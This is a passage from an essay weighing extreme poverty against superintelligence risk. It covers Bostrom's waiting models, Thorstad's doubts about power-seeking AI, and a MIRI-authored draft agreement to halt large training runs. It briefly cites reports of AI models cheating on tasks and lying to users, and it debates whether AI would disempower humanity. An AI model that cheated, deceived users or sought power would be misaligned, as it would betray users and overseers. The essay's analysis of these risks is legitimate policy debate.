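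The calculation does not work for people in extreme poverty. Taken literally, it implies that life is worth nothing to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. People living on $3.00 a day consume about $1,100 a year, and they plainly do not think they would be better off dead. Because the formula gets the value of their lives so wrong, it cannot be used to decide what risks they should take.

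Bostrom's argument also assumes that poor people would receive the benefits. Suppose only one in ten did. If those who benefited could expect 1,400 years of life, the gamble would still raise poor people's average life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent. If they could expect only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 5 per cent. The case for gambling on poor people's behalf therefore requires either extraordinary medicine or a fair distribution of more ordinary benefits, and governments have not managed to distribute even food fairly.

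The comparison with surgery fits ageing much better than poverty. Nobody can cure old age at present, so a patient might reasonably accept a dangerous operation. Extreme poverty already has a treatment that works, at a cost of about half a per cent of world output a year. It would be hard to justify withholding that treatment and then citing the severity of poverty as a reason to risk a singularity.

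Ending extreme poverty first would also make it easier to wait. In Bostrom's tables, people who value each year 3 per cent less than the one before should wait 2.6 years if the starting risk is 20 per cent and safety improves by 10 per cent a year. If superintelligence would also make life twice as good, they should launch it at once. People with worse lives have more to gain from haste, so ending poverty would remove one of the better arguments for risking everyone's life, even if it did not make the machine safer.

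Pogge's own philosophy suggests a further reply to the student who wanted to recruit him. He has argued that rich countries help cause severe poverty through unfair rules on trade, debt and resources, so they owe the poor justice rather than charity. If he is right, they can't settle what they owe by investing in a singularity. A man who owes his neighbour money shouldn't put it into a risky venture without asking, even if he expects to pay back more. People in extreme poverty have had almost no say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

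An activist choosing a cause still has to decide how likely the danger from AI is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts a main argument for it, that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power helps to achieve almost any goal. He replies that money would help him achieve his goals too, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that many systems would want power enough to permanently disempower everyone to get it. He finds that neither the usual informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems establish this.

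He also asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act in a real situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to models that cheat on their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. But cheating on a programming task is very different from overthrowing humanity, and Thorstad can fairly ask how one would lead to the other.

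If these doubts are justified, Thorstad writes, work on poverty, global health and climate change may be relatively more attractive. The doubts also weaken the case for delay. In the waiting model, with s at 0.5 per cent and k at 5 per cent, lowering the initial transition risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent reduces the best wait from 16 years to none. Thorstad also doubts that a singularity will happen at all, and someone who shares that doubt has no reason to expect superintelligence to end poverty if people don't.

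### Proposals to wait

The authors of the 2025 draft agreement work at MIRI and are far more worried. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main limits would apply to training, the process that produces an AI model:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many.
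- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The coalition would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers reach the same abilities while staying within the limits. People could keep using existing AI.

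Scher and colleagues explain why one country would achieve little by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States did so, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without stopping anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They think their plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist.

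Bostrom lists many ways such a halt could go wrong. If governments exempted their armed forces, AI research would move into secret military projects. If chips kept improving during the halt, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become tyrannical, and a temporary ban might become permanent. The draft tries to address the first two risks by covering governments as well as companies and by restricting research and tracking chips. The others are harder for it to address, since an effective ban needs a powerful enforcer and has no fixed end.

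Bostrom and Scher and colleagues disagree about when to pause AI development. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a nearly superintelligent system exists, so he thinks an early halt would waste time. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because after that developers might go from human-level to vastly superhuman systems within months, without a chance to stop in between. If Bostrom is right about research and they are right about speed, the most useful time to pause is also when a pause is hardest to arrange. In that case, a tested agreement to pause between the leading countries would be valuable even before they used it.

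None of this requires an end to war or poverty. The draft agreement would end when people know how to build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. A late 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people asks for a ban on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition leaves some room for social demands, since people might withhold their consent until they are guaranteed a share of the benefits. The statement does not specify how much support is enough or whether support in poor countries counts as much as support in rich ones.

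A ban would still require some social progress, because the United States and China would have to trust each other's inspectors, or at least tolerate them. That is much less than a general peace, and the two countries could do it while remaining rivals. Making the end of war or poverty a formal condition for lifting the ban would be a mistake, even for someone who wants a long delay. If every war had to end first, any warlord could prolong the ban by continuing to fight. Either condition would also keep the ban in force after the machines were safe enough to help, and would give governments that expect to gain from AI a better excuse to leave.
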